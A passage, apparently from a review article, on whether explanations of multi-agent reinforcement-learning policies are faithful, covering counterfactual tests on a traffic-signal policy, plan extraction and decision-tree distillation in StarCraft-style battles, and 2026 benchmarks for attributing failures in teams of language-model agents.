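An explanation is faithful if it matches how the policy chooses its actions. Suppose a program attributes signal B's staying green to a long northern queue. An operator would probably accept this, but B's network may have learned to rely on the time of day, because long queues in training always came at rush hour. The explanation would then be wrong when the operator needs it, such as when a queue forms at noon.

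One can test this explanation by feeding B's network the same observation but with a shorter queue. If B still holds the green light, queue length was not the deciding factor.

Wai and colleagues tested their explanations by having a team follow the extracted plans in a StarCraft-style battle environment. The team won 93.2 per cent of its games, compared with 93.7 per cent for the original policy. This is good evidence that the plans contain most of what it takes to win, but weaker evidence about failures, because plans that leave out a rare situation can still win almost as often. The test also does not show that the agents choose their actions for the reasons the plans suggest, because two teams can win equally often by different means.

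The same problem affects trees that serve only as explanations. A tree that picks the network's action in 99 per cent of 10,000 steps still differs in 100, and a failure that depends on ten unusual steps could lie entirely within those 100. HydraViper's weighting should help because it concentrates training on situations where a wrong action has serious consequences. However, the weights come from learned value estimates, and if those are wrong in the situation that led to the failure, training may neglect it. Before relying on a tree, an investigator should run the recorded observations from the failure through both the tree and the network to check that they pick the same actions.

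In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) show each agent's recent actions alongside the inputs that most influenced them. In StarCraft battles, this revealed patterns such as fleeing and concentrating fire on one enemy. They conclude that the explanations match human reasoning and foster trust. An explanation that matches human reasoning is easier to believe but no more likely to be true, because a policy may work in a way that no person would.

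### Teams that leave a written record

Much of the 2026 work on failure attribution is about teams of language-model agents, which record their messages and tool calls as text. On a benchmark of 184 failures, the best combination of methods in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* identified the right agent 72.3 per cent of the time and the right step 50.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy tended to fall as the records got longer. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0 and 63.3 per cent on a different set of failures. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed one action or tool response in recorded runs and let the agents continue. When the original run had failed, 85.7 per cent of the continuations with verified outcomes succeeded. A but-for test could therefore find many "causes" of the same failure, and some runs might have succeeded on a second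 try without any change. ASCon compares the text of each step with the task and the agent's role, so it can use a message that contradicts the instructions as evidence. But a traffic signal's log contains only entries such as "queue 14, phase 3". A program could turn this into a sentence, but it would give no reason for the choice, and whether phase 3 was a mistake depends on how the traffic then moved.
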